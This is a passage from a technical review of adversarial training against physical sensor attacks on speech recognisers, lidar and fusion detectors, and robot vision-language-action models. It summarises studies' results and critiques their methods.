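Many organisations take a public speech model, adapt it to their own language or recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can't compute gradients for the private model but can for the public one. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) found that perturbations made for one model caused a word error rate of 80% or more in another model adapted from the same public model. When the two models were unrelated, one such attack caused a word error rate of only 14%.

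*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) adapted four public models, including two versions of Whisper, to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attack perturbations had at most 0.2% of the speech's power, which is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of at least 27 dB. After ordinary adaptation, the average word error rate (WER) was 16.4% without an attack and 92.6% under attacks computed on the public model. Standard adversarial training reduced the WER under attack to 42.8% but raised the WER without an attack to 20.3%. The paper's own method, also called TransferBreaker, had a WER of 27.8% under attack and 18.9% without one.

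The method relies on computing many of its training perturbations on the public model, as the assumed attacker would. When perturbations are small, the loss in training is approximately

$$\text{standard: } L + \epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \text{public model: } L + \epsilon\, g'u$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit per sample and $g$ is the gradient of the private model's loss $L$ with respect to the waveform. The vector $u$ contains the signs of the public model's gradient. Standard training has to make $g$ small in every direction. Training on the public model's perturbations only has to make $g$ point away from $u$. For example, if $g = (3, -4)$ and $u = (1, 1)$, then $g'u = -1$, so the public model's attack slightly lowers the loss. But the best possible attack raises it by $7\epsilon$.

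An attacker who knows the defence can exploit this by training a substitute model with the same method, and Nafez and colleagues tested such an attack. To resist it, TransferBreaker draws half of its training perturbations from a search that starts with the public model's gradient and gradually shifts to the private model's. Each step of that search needs gradients from both models. TransferBreaker also keeps the model's internal representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of clean speech. The table shows WERs averaged over three models and over Polish and Portuguese.

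| Perturbations used in training | No attack | Attack computed on public model | Attack computed on substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| Public model and standard | 17% | 29% | 45% |
| TransferBreaker | 16% | 24% | 43% |

The last column is the better guide to security because an attacker can train a substitute. TransferBreaker still did best in that column, but it beat adding standard adversarial examples by only about 2 percentage points. An attacker with access to the private model might do more damage than either attack in the table.

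### Speech that sounds normal but breaks the limit

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely the protection can depend on the form of the perturbation. The attack uses a neural network trained on large amounts of audio to convert speech into features. It alters the features slightly, then turns them back into sound with a second network, called a vocoder. The limit on the size of the change applies to the features, so individual samples of the waveform can change much more than a sample-by-sample limit would allow.

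The table shows word error rates (WERs) for a small version of Whisper on English speech, before and after one of the four kinds of adversarial training that Liao and colleagues tested.

| Attack | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.7% |
| Gradient attack with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2% |
| Momentum attack with steadier gradients | 78.8% | 30.3% |
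| Altered features | 75.4% | 71.3% |

The other three kinds of adversarial training gave similar results, as did tests on Chinese. Turning speech into features and back without an attack gave a WER of only 6.6%, so the conversion itself did not cause these results. Ten volunteers could not distinguish the attacked recordings from the originals in 86% of pairs, and their transcripts had a WER of 5.5%.

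The 8.7% word error rate (WER) for ordinary gradient attacks is probably too low, because Liao and colleagues computed every attack on an undefended model and then applied it to the adversarially trained one. An attack that transfers better between models raised the WER to 30.3%, and an adaptive attack, designed against the trained model itself, could raise it further.

Liao and colleagues also played 100 attacked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for normal speech recorded in the same way. The attack still worked after playback even though the search for it did not model room acoustics, unlike the pattern that Xie and colleagues optimised without RIRs. That pattern had to produce one particular speaker's name, whereas Liao and colleagues' attack could cause any errors. The playback test compared speech with and without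 the attack, so it does not show whether adversarial training helps over the air.

### What training without a room leaves untested

Chen and colleagues tested only digital attacks because they consider attacks over the air weaker, since the room distorts them. This is true if the limit on the size of the attack applies to what the microphone records. Training that protects against every change of up to 0.002 in the recording also protects against changes distorted by echoes, as long as they are below 0.002 when they reach the microphone. Including room effects in the training would then mainly exclude changes that cannot occur, which might improve accuracy on normal speech.

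But sound played through a loudspeaker can exceed that limit. With the strong echo in the earlier example, a tone sent at 0.002 could arrive at 0.0036, and the attacker can also turn up the volume. People nearby might hear the sound and take it for music or background noise.

The speech also changes on its way to the microphone. A distant voice arrives with its own echoes and is harder to recognise even without an attack, so a smaller perturbation may be enough to cause an error. Tests that add perturbations directly to stored recordings don't measure the combined effect of these changes and the attack.

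Timing also matters, as it did for radar. An attacker in the room can't know exactly when someone will speak, so the training would need to include patterns that work at many delays and on many sentences, like the repeating one Xie and colleagues used.

A designer could simulate different rooms in the training loop described earlier by drawing new values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ at each step. Backpropagation through a simulated room convolves the gradient with the time-reversed RIR, which takes little computation compared with a large speech model.

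## What has been shown for lidar and for lidar combined with cameras?

Adversarial training has made lidar detectors much better at finding vehicles that carry strange objects, with little loss of accuracy on normal scenes. It has also helped a system that combines lidar with a camera, although training against attacks on only one of the two sensors can do more harm than good. None of the training experiments described below used spoofed laser signals. The evidence on spoofing comes from a test of nine detectors trained in the usual way, and it raises the possibility that a common training technique makes detectors more likely to report objects that aren't there.

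### From laser pulses to points

If a lidar pulse returns after a time $\tau$, the surface that reflected it is at a distance of

$$r = \frac{c\tau}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reflection after 100 nanoseconds therefore comes from 15 metres away. The sensor combines this distance with the pulse's horizontal angle $\theta$ and vertical angle $\phi$ to place a point at $(r\cos\phi\cos\theta,\; r\cos\phi\sin\theta,\; r\sin\phi)$. The points from one full turn make up a point cloud. In ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues model a lidar with 64 beams and 2,651 horizontal directions, or about 170,000 rays per turn. At 20 metres, neighbouring rays of the same beam are about 5 cm apart.

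Ray casting works out what each ray would hit first. Suppose a ray normally reaches a wall 30 metres away. A phantom point at 18 metres replaces the wall's point, because a real car there would block the ray. In 1% of such cases, ATLAS keeps the wall as a second echo. A phantom point at 35 metres is removed, because the wall would hide it.

These rules are correct for solid objects but may be too strict for laser signals. An attacker's pulse doesn't have to pass through the wall, so a late enough pulse might produce a point behind it. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) lets the attacker shift points both nearer and farther than the real surface. Occlusion checks can also use such impossible points as clues to an attack.

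To simulate removal, ATLAS follows one real vehicle from frame to frame and centres a sector 16 degrees high on it. It then deletes each point in the sector with a probability that depends on the sector's width, using rates from published hardware tests.

### Nine detectors under simulated spoofing

Zhang and colleagues attacked nine detectors on 195 drives from the Waymo dataset. The table shows two of their twelve attack settings. In the injection setting, a phantom of 500 to 1,000 points stays in a fixed place as the car approaches. In the removal setting, the attack deletes 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector.

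| Detector | Lidar frames used | Score without attack | Phantoms reported | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| LoGoNet, with cameras | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
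| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The widest sector, 60 degrees, is less damaging than the 20-degree one described earlier, which left no points. A tenth of the points remain, and PTT still detects half of the vehicles.

Detectors that missed fewer vehicles generally reported more phantoms. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors over all settings, the ranking on removal accounted for 87% of the variation in the ranking on injection. They conclude that detectors with better scores on normal data resist removal better but injection worse.

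Results under attack seem to depend more on the number of frames a detector uses than on its score. DSVT uses a single frame and scores almost as well as the best detectors, yet its results under attack are close to those of the other single-frame detectors. The two versions of CenterPoint allow a more direct comparison. Using four frames instead of one reduced missed vehicles from 77% to 59% but raised reported phantoms from 32% to 45%.

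Part of the trade-off may come from the overlap of 0.7 that ATLAS requires before a box counts. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size placed 0.8 metres too far forward has an overlap just under 0.7. If the car is a phantom, ATLAS records a failed injection, even though the self-driving car might still brake. It records a successful removal if the car is real, even though the detector found it. A detector that places its boxes imprecisely will therefore appear resistant to injection and vulnerable to removal. Repeating the count with a looser threshold would show how much of the trade-off remains.

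Raising the confidence required for a detection would remove only some of the phantoms. For most detectors and injection settings, at least a fifth of the reported phantoms had a confidence above 0.7.

Adding a camera did not solve the problem either. LoGoNet, which combines lidar and camera data, still reported 37% of the phantom cars, even though the attacks left the camera images unchanged and those images showed no car there. It uses images mainly to add detail to the lidar data and does not explicitly check whether the two sensors agree. Under removal attacks, it missed fewer vehicles than any other single-frame detector tested.

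### Does pasting recorded vehicles teach detectors to report phantoms?

Many developers enlarge their training data by copying recorded vehicles, with their labels, from some scenes into others. This technique, called ground-truth sampling, improves accuracy on normal data. It also resembles an injection attack, since ATLAS builds its phantoms from recorded vehicles too. The pasting often ignores occlusion, so a wall may remain visible through a pasted car. A detector could use such errors to recognise a phantom, but in the training data the pasted cars that contain them are labelled as real vehicles.

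Zhang and colleagues propose this as a reason why strong detectors report more phantoms. They also consider that detectors which use several frames may carry a phantom forward in memory. Their measurements suggest memory has a limited effect. When a removal attack on CenterPoint-4f ended, its success rate fell from about 90% to about 15% at the first clean frame, although the other three frames in memory had been attacked.

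Zhang and colleagues do not report the obvious test, which is to train the same detector with and without ground-truth sampling and attack both versions. Their evidence comes from a memory module they added to PHiM. The module predicts which parts of the surroundings should be occupied, compares this prediction with the new measurement and filters out unlikely points. In this experiment, it carried information between sectors of a single lidar rotation, not between successive rotations.

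The module lowered the success rate of removal attacks in all six settings, by up to 4.6 percentage points. It raised the success rate of injection attacks in five settings, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, and lowered it by 0.6 points in the sixth. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors could not have built up over time within a single turn, so the result supports ground-truth sampling as the cause.

This argument rules out only one alternative explanation. Without an attack, the module also raised PHiM's score from 49.0 to 54.3, and a detector that finds more real vehicles may also find more copies of them. The comparison did not vary ground-truth sampling, and both versions trained on only a twentieth of the Waymo data. Differences of one or two points could come from chance in training.

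Ground-truth sampling alone also does not explain why MSF-8f reports more phantoms than CenterPoint, unless the two trained with different amounts of it or stronger detectors learn more from it. It remains a plausible cause, and could easily be tested by training one detector without pasted vehicles, one with ordinary pasting and one with pasting that respects occlusion. If the explanation is right, the detector trained with ordinary pasting should report the most phantoms, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy on normal scenes.

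### What training against spoofing would require

Ground-truth sampling labels an inserted vehicle as a vehicle. This can conflict with adversarial training against injection, which must label a phantom vehicle as no vehicle because the road is empty. If the phantom looks exactly like a real car and half of such training examples carry each label, the usual loss is lowest when the detector always gives a 50% probability that a vehicle is present, and more training cannot improve on this.

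The detector therefore needs some difference between phantom and real cars to learn from. A sparse phantom lets the background show through, because ray casting deletes only the points on rays that the phantom occupies. Earlier frames may show that the car appeared suddenly, and a camera may show an empty road where the phantom is. Denser phantoms offer fewer clues. For MSF-8f, the success rate of fixed-position injection rose from 23% with 100 to 200 points to 54% with 500 to 1,000.

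In a removal attack, the correct label is still "vehicle". But a detector that learned to report vehicles in completely blank sectors would also report them in sectors that are blank for ordinary reasons, which would worsen the trade-off.

Deleting points at random is also unlikely to produce the most harmful training examples. You et al. divided the view of a car into wedges one degree wide and attacked those that contributed most to detection. With 20 wedges, they hid 96.6% of nearby cars in the nuScenes driving dataset, compared with 73.5% and 78.3% for two earlier methods that target the middle of the car. There are about 155 million ways to choose 15 wedges out of 30, so a few random draws per training example would usually miss the most harmful choice. You et al. suggest adversarial training as a possible defence but do not test it.

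### Objects on car roofs

Researchers have adversarially trained lidar detectors against a different threat, an object strapped to a car's roof that makes the detector miss the car. Like a sticker on a road sign, the object is not a sensor-level attack, but again the forward model is ray casting and the attacker is limited to measurements a real sensor could produce.

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, represented the object's surface as a mesh of 320 triangles. With the sensor at the origin, a ray in direction $d$ meets the plane of a triangle at the distance

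$$r = \frac{n \cdot v}{n \cdot d}$$

where $v$ is one corner of the triangle and $n$ is perpendicular to its surface. As long as the ray hits the same triangle, moving a corner changes $r$ smoothly, so a search can use gradients to reshape the object. That did not work for PIXOR, the detector used in the training tests, because it only records whether each small block of space contains a point. For PIXOR, Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most harmful shapes.

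They optimised one shape to hide as many vehicles as possible from the detector, then tested two defences. The first placed a random object on one vehicle in each training scene. The second, adversarial training, alternated between making the object more harmful and updating the detector. To save computation, they changed the object only once per round and restarted from a random shape every 30 steps.

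The table shows how often the object hid a vehicle that PIXOR had detected without it. For the everyday objects, the search could move each surface point by at most 3 cm.

| Object on the roof | Normal training | Random objects in training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shape | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
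| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Bicycle | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Training with random objects provided most of the protection. The undefended detector had probably been trained on very few vehicles with objects on their roofs, and even an unaltered couch hid the vehicle from it 23.3% of the time. So much of its weakness came from unfamiliarity with such objects, which random examples can correct. Searching for worst-case objects during training still helped, especially against couches and tables. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was 74.4 after normal training, 74.9 with random objects and 74.0 with adversarial training.

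Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to optimise a new shape against each defended detector, so the attack could adapt to the defence. A stronger search could still find more effective adversarial shapes, but the genetic algorithm did about as well as a gradient search on a similar undefended detector that does provide gradients.

There is some evidence that ray casting is accurate enough for solid objects. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), researchers optimised an object in simulation, 3D-printed it and drove past it with a real lidar. The detection system missed the object in all 36 frames but detected an ordinary box in 12 of 18. This result does not show whether ray casting is accurate enough for laser signals.

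### Adding a camera

A camera provides information that lidar lacks, but it also lets an attacker exploit colours and patterns. Tu, Li and colleagues optimised both the shape and the surface pattern of an object on a vehicle's roof in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021). They rendered the same object into the lidar data and the camera image so that the two measurements agreed.

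On the larger dataset, the object caused an error 49.8% of the time, either by hiding the vehicle or by creating a false detection elsewhere. The rate was 49.6% when the object was optimised against the camera branch alone and 15.3% when it was optimised against the lidar branch alone. A lidar-only detector made errors 32.6% of the time under a lidar attack. Adding the camera therefore reduced errors from attacks on the lidar alone but increased them when the attacker could also choose the object's appearance.

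Tu and colleagues kept one object throughout training and updated it five times for each update of the detector, because building an object from scratch at every training step would have taken too long. They also tested feature denoising, which adds layers that average each image feature with related features elsewhere in the picture.

| Defence | Vehicles hidden | Attacks that cause a false detection | Either error |
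|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% |
| Adversarial training | 7.8% | Not reported | 15.0% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 3.6% | 7.5% | 10.8% |

The combined defence reduced hidden vehicles by 92% but false detections by only 36%. The rate of false detections after adversarial training alone is missing, but it must have been at least 7.1%, because hidden vehicles account for 7.8 of the 15.0 percentage points. Feature denoising may therefore have done little to reduce false detections. Average precision without an attack fell only from 84.6 to 84.0.

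Many of the remaining false detections were far from the attacked car. The detector combines the sensors by looking up the image features at the pixel that corresponds to each lidar point. Things far apart in space can be next to each other in the image, such as a car roof 10 metres away and a stretch of road 60 metres away. An error of a few pixels then attaches the object's image features to points on the distant road.

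Such errors occur even without an attack, because a lidar scans continuously while a camera takes its picture at one instant. If a full turn takes 0.1 seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres between the first and last points. Image features also draw on surrounding pixels, so the object affects an area larger than itself. Tu and colleagues conclude that the detector needs a better way of matching pixels to points. Adversarial training can make the detector less sensitive to a wrong match but does not correct it.

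### Training on one sensor can weaken the other

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports much less encouraging results with digital attacks. These attacks changed pixel values slightly or shifted lidar points, without requiring the camera and lidar data to agree. The study compared early fusion, which combines the data from both sensors at the input, with late fusion, which first processes each sensor's data separately.

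Training against attacks on the whole image made both kinds of detector worse under lidar attacks. Training against lidar attacks usually made them worse under image attacks, but by less. The exception was a late-fusion detector trained on lidar attacks confined to the boxes around cars, whose performance under image attacks barely dropped. Training sometimes lowered performance even under attacks on the sensor targeted in training.

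One possible cause is that training shifts the detector's reliance from one sensor to the other. For example, if a detector gives equal weight to camera and lidar evidence, a lidar attack that lowers the lidar evidence by 1 lowers the combined score by 0.5. If training against image attacks changes the weights to 20% for the camera and 80% for the lidar, the same attack lowers the score by 0.8. Wang and colleagues did not measure these weights, so this explanation is untested.

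Lower accuracy on normal scenes explains part of the effect. Training on whole-image attacks reduced the early-fusion detector's mean average precision from 0.361 to 0.200. A detector that starts at 0.200 will do worse than the original under a weak lidar attack, even if the attack does not lower its score. Comparing how far each detector's score fell under attack would separate a general loss of accuracy from a loss of robustness to lidar attacks.

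The training method may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues used a single gradient step per example, the kind of training that led to catastrophic overfitting in RF fingerprinting. Their test set contained only 202 frames, though they report similar results on a second dataset.

Training against attacks on both sensors at once gave better results, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The early-fusion detector became more robust than the original to attacks on the whole image or point cloud, while the late-fusion detector remained worse than the original under image attacks. When the attack shifted only lidar points inside the boxes around cars, every adversarially trained fusion detector did worse than its original version.

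Confining the training attacks to those boxes almost always gave the best results, even against attacks on the whole input. This helps reconcile these findings with the large gains from training on roof objects. A single object that looks consistent to both sensors allows a far smaller set of perturbations than independent changes to every pixel and point, and a detector can learn to resist it while discarding less useful information. The two studies also used different detectors and measures, so the size of the perturbation set may not fully explain the difference.

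### Driving scenarios with re-rendered lidar

Ray casting can also show how a scene would look if other road users behaved differently. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searches for movements of nearby vehicles that would make a self-driving system plan a dangerous path, rather than for sensor-level attacks. When the search moves a vehicle, the simulator deletes the vehicle's old lidar points and fills the gap with background. It then adds points at the new position and deletes any points the vehicle now hides.

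The search only allows movements that avoid the human driver's original path, so that path remains safe and serves as the training label. The table shows how often a planning system called P3 planned a path that led to a collision within five seconds.

| Training | Original scenes | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Further training on difficult real scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
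| Training with generated scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Training on generated scenes reduced collisions, but training on difficult real scenes achieved about three-quarters of the same reduction. The 17.7% could also understate the remaining risk if the generated scenes were designed for the original planner. P3 collided in 32.0% of scenes designed for it, but in only 6.8% to 14.0% of scenes designed for three other planners. A retrained planner may likewise collide less often in scenes designed for the original planner than in scenes designed for the retrained one.

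*Adv3D* (2023) changes the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead instead of its movements, while keeping it within the range of real vehicle shapes. On 100 recorded highway scenes, the worst shapes reduced one system's average precision from 88.2 to 80.1 and increased its average sideways acceleration by 37%. These figures do not measure the benefit of training on the shapes.

The *Adv3D* results still matter for anyone who generates training scenes, because the search found these shapes only when the simulator let the self-driving car react and re-rendered the lidar from its new position. Shapes found without this feedback left average precision essentially unchanged, at 88.3. AdvSim kept the self-driving car on a fixed path during its search, so it may have missed scenes in which a small early error leads to a larger one.

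## What has been shown for cameras and the robots that use them?

Training on simulated camera attacks has made robots and object detectors more reliable against the same kinds of simulated attack. A robot model that had been very easy to disrupt improved the most. There is much less evidence from physical attacks, and in the studies below only one trained defence was tested against a real light source, a spotlight on the robot's workspace. Real attacks on undefended robots did far more damage than most of the simulations suggested.

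### From the lens to the picture

Each pixel of a camera sensor measures only brightness, so most cameras cover the pixels with a pattern of coloured filters. In the common Bayer pattern, rows of green and red filters alternate with rows of blue and green ones. The readings form the raw image, in which each pixel has a value for only one colour. An image processor estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. The processor also reduces noise and corrects the colour balance.

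Laser light and projected images pass through all of these stages. Electromagnetic interference enters later, on the cable between the sensor and the processor. Ultrasound can blur the image without affecting the light measurement. It shakes the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, so the camera compensates for movement that never happened.

The lens matters too, because every lens weakens fine detail more than coarse detail, and how much more varies from lens to lens. If one lens keeps 50% of the contrast in a pattern of thin stripes and another keeps 5%, the stripes reach the sensor with ten times as much contrast through the first.

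### Attacks that work on only one camera

Phan and colleagues measured how much differences between image processors affect an attack. They photographed images on a monitor, altered the raw data and ran it through two commercial image processors and two simple processing programs. When the data went through the processor the alteration was computed for, the classifier named the attacker's chosen class in 93.5 to 98.2% of cases. When alterations made for one commercial processor went through the other, the classifier made an error of any kind in only 28.4% of cases in one direction and 34.3% in the other.

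They then designed alterations to fail on every other camera. If $f$ is the attacked camera with its classifier, $f_i$ are the others and $s$ is the class the attacker wants, the search minimises

$$L(f(x+\delta),\, s) + \sum_i L(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x))$$

The first term pushes the output for the attacked camera towards $s$, and the second keeps the outputs for the other cameras unchanged. Using both terms hardly reduced the attack's success on its target processor, and errors on any other processor fell below 5%.

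The same approach worked for lenses. Phan and colleagues displayed the altered images on the monitor, so the pattern passed through a real lens, and they kept the processor the same. About 90% of attacks succeeded through the intended lens, and fewer than 10% also worked through the other. The researchers think the patterns rely on the levels of detail that each lens passes best.

Their results affect anyone who trains a defence, though they did not train one themselves. Training examples computed for one camera may have almost no effect with another, so a company that changes its camera supplier might have to train again. It would also have to repeat its tests, since old attacks could fail on the new camera and make the model look robust. Cruder attacks, such as blinding the sensor, probably depend less on which camera is used.

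### Six simulated attacks on robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. In *Phantom Menace*, published in March 2026, Lu and colleagues tested four such models: OpenVLA, its variant OpenVLA-OFT, pi0 and pi0-fast. They used LIBERO, a robot simulator with four groups of tasks. Spatial tasks vary the layout of the same objects, Object tasks vary the objects, Goal tasks vary what the robot should do in a fixed scene, and Long tasks require longer sequences of actions.

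Two of their six camera attacks start from recordings. For laser blinding, they shone a laser into a real camera, saved the resulting pattern $p$ and blended it with each simulated image $x$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1 for a weak attack, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.9 for a strong one. For light projection, an image projected onto a white background was recorded and overlaid on the scene.

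They computed the other four from descriptions in earlier research:

- Laser stripes add a coloured band, imitating a flickering laser. The attack exploits the same row-by-row read-out as *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) and *They See Me Rollin'* (2021).
- Electromagnetic stripes turn parts of the picture purple.
- Electromagnetic truncation cuts out a block of rows, moves the rest up and fills the gap at the bottom with repeated rows.
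- Ultrasound blur averages pixels along the path of an imagined movement.

Recording a pattern makes it realistic, but the blending may still be wrong. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, two pixels that were 100 steps apart end up 10 steps apart, and a model can learn to use the remaining contrast. A real sensor at its maximum reading would record the same value for both pixels, so there would be no contrast between them for the model to use.

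A projected pattern recorded on a white background and overlaid at a fixed strength also does not reproduce two effects reported in *SLAP* (2020), a study of images projected onto stop signs. The colours that a projector could produce differed between the red and white parts of the sign, and the attack weakened quickly as the surroundings became brighter.

### What the training changed

Lu and colleagues first trained each model on normal data, then continued training on a mixture in which 30% of the data was attacked. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed before and after this second stage, averaged over the four groups. All attacks are of medium strength.

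| Simulated attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 → 74 | 97 → 96 | 94 → 92 | 86 → 86 |
| Laser blinding | 53 → 70 | 95 → 97 | 92 → 92 | 84 → 85 |
| Light projection | 42 → 45 | 96 → 96 | 91 → 92 | 85 → 85 |
| Laser stripes | 24 → 68 | 90 → 96 | 90 → 92 | 79 → 85 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 43 → 62 | 96 → 96 | 92 → 92 | 84 → 84 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4 → 16 | 75 → 93 | 84 → 91 | 81 → 82 |
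| Ultrasound blur | 0 → 44 | 68 → 97 | 89 → 93 | 79 → 84 |

OpenVLA improved the most because it had the most room to improve. Training raised its success rate on Object tasks under ultrasound blur from 0.0% to 66.6%. But on Long tasks, its success rate fell from 14.0% to 11.8% under light projection and stayed at zero under truncation.

Under medium attacks, performance improved in 72 of the 96 combinations of model, task group and attack, stayed the same in 5 and got worse in 19, although Lu and colleagues write that it improved "across the board". None of the 19 losses was larger than 2.6 percentage points, so many could be due to chance.

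Adversarial training usually lowered the success rate on normal images by no more than about 3 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. The exception was pi0 on Long tasks, where the rate fell by 7.8 points, from 85.2% to 77.4%. That loss is larger than pi0's gain against most of the attacks on the same tasks.

Medium attacks were a poor test of the training for the three stronger models because they did little damage even without it. Strong blur reduced pi0's average from 94% to 61%, but Lu and colleagues report no results for trained models under strong attacks, even though the training included such attacks. They also report no comparison with models given the same amount of extra training on normal data only.

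The test used the same six types of attack as the training. Lu and colleagues call these attacks "out-of-distribution", which is true relative to normal images but not to the training data. They also report no results for trained models against the study's two microphone attacks. One of these drowned out the spoken instruction and reduced pi0's success on Goal tasks from 95.8% to 4.6%.

The simulator may make some models look robust. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of Object tasks with no instruction, because each scene revealed the task. Lu and colleagues suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast may have memorised which actions belong to which scene. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* reports that four leading models that completed at least 90% of the LIBERO tasks fell to nearly 0% after small changes to the tasks or object positions.

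A robot that has memorised a movement needs little from the camera, so training on damaged images might teach it to rely more on that memory. Moving the objects during tests under attack would show whether the trained models still use the camera images.

### Does the simulation match the real robot?

Lu and colleagues also attacked a real robot arm that had two cameras, using attack settings found in simulation. They had retrained the models on one hour of human-guided demonstrations of a single task, picking up a block and putting it somewhere else. None of these models had adversarial training. The table compares the average success rate under strong simulated attacks with the number of successes in ten real trials.

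| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT: simulated, real | pi0: simulated, real | pi0-fast: simulated, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Light projection | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
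| Ultrasound blur | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |

In simulation, pi0 completed 73% to 97% of tasks under medium ultrasound blur, depending on the group. With the real arm, it completed one of ten. Simulated electromagnetic stripes barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, but it failed every trial with real ones.

Lu and colleagues see "strong alignment" between the physical and simulated results. This is fair for the microphone attacks, where a false voice command stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely in both settings, while pi0 and pi0-fast still completed most tasks. For camera attacks, the results agree mainly in showing that the attacks do harm. The simulation greatly underestimated the damage to the three stronger models, and it ranked light projection and electromagnetic stripes as mild when both were severe in the physical tests.

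Something other than the simulated images may explain the fall in success rate. Models trained on an hour of demonstrations may be more fragile than models trained on LIBERO data, the real task was different, and the settings found by the search may have been more damaging than the three fixed strengths. Ten trials give only a rough success rate, but chance can't explain a fall from around 90% to no successes in ten.

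An experiment could separate these causes by saving images from the real cameras during an attack and simulating the same attack on clean images of the same scene. If the robot model responded differently to the two sets, the cause would be the simulation, and if it failed equally on both, the cause would be the model or the task.

If the simulated attacks were too mild, the trained models learned to resist attacks weaker than real ones. The trained models never controlled the real arm, so this study doesn't show whether training would have raised any of the zeros in the table.

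### Simulating interference before the picture exists

Lu and colleagues simulate electromagnetic stripes by applying a colour formula to the finished picture. The formula turns a grey pixel with red, green and blue values of 100 into a bright purple one with values of (250, 50, 250). Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) simulate the stripes more faithfully in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* by reproducing the fault that causes the purple.

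A camera sends its raw image to the processor one row at a time. If interference corrupts a row, the tested processors discard it and put the next row in its place. The processor then reads a row of blue and green values as green and red ones. Green readings end up in the red and blue parts of the picture, turning that part of the image purple. The colours return to normal when the processor discards a second row, so each purple stripe lies between two discarded rows.

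Their simulation deletes rows from a raw image, moves the remaining rows up, fills the gap at the bottom and then processes the image as usual. If it deletes five rows above a car, the box that labels the car in the training data also has to move up five pixels.

To check the simulation, the researchers attacked four real camera sensors, worked out which rows each attack had removed, and then deleted the same rows from clean images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated and real raw images scored about 0.9, which is as high as the score for two clean photographs of the same scene. Deleting random rows instead gave about 0.5.

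This is good evidence that the simulation produces accurate images when the lost rows are known. The simulation cannot predict which rows a given signal will remove, and Zhang and colleagues placed the stripes at random for tests on public image collections. They also call the simulated images statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Part of their evidence is that the scores of eleven object detectors did not differ significantly between the two, but a comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate difference.

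They then trained three detectors further on 700 images, either clean or with simulated stripes. The table shows mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Further training on clean images, attacked | Further training on striped images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
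| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training on striped images recovered between a fifth and a third of the performance that the detectors lost under attack. In the comparison runs, more training on clean images alone made two detectors worse under attack, but it gave Faster R-CNN half of the improvement that striped images did. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the retrained detectors performed on clean images, so any loss of performance there is unknown.

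They describe the training test as preliminary and say they have not tried the trained detectors on physically captured attacks. That would be a natural next test, since they already had real attack images from checking the simulation. Simulating an attack image took 0.49 seconds, compared with 96 seconds to produce a real one, so a practical approach would be to train on simulated images and keep the real ones for testing.

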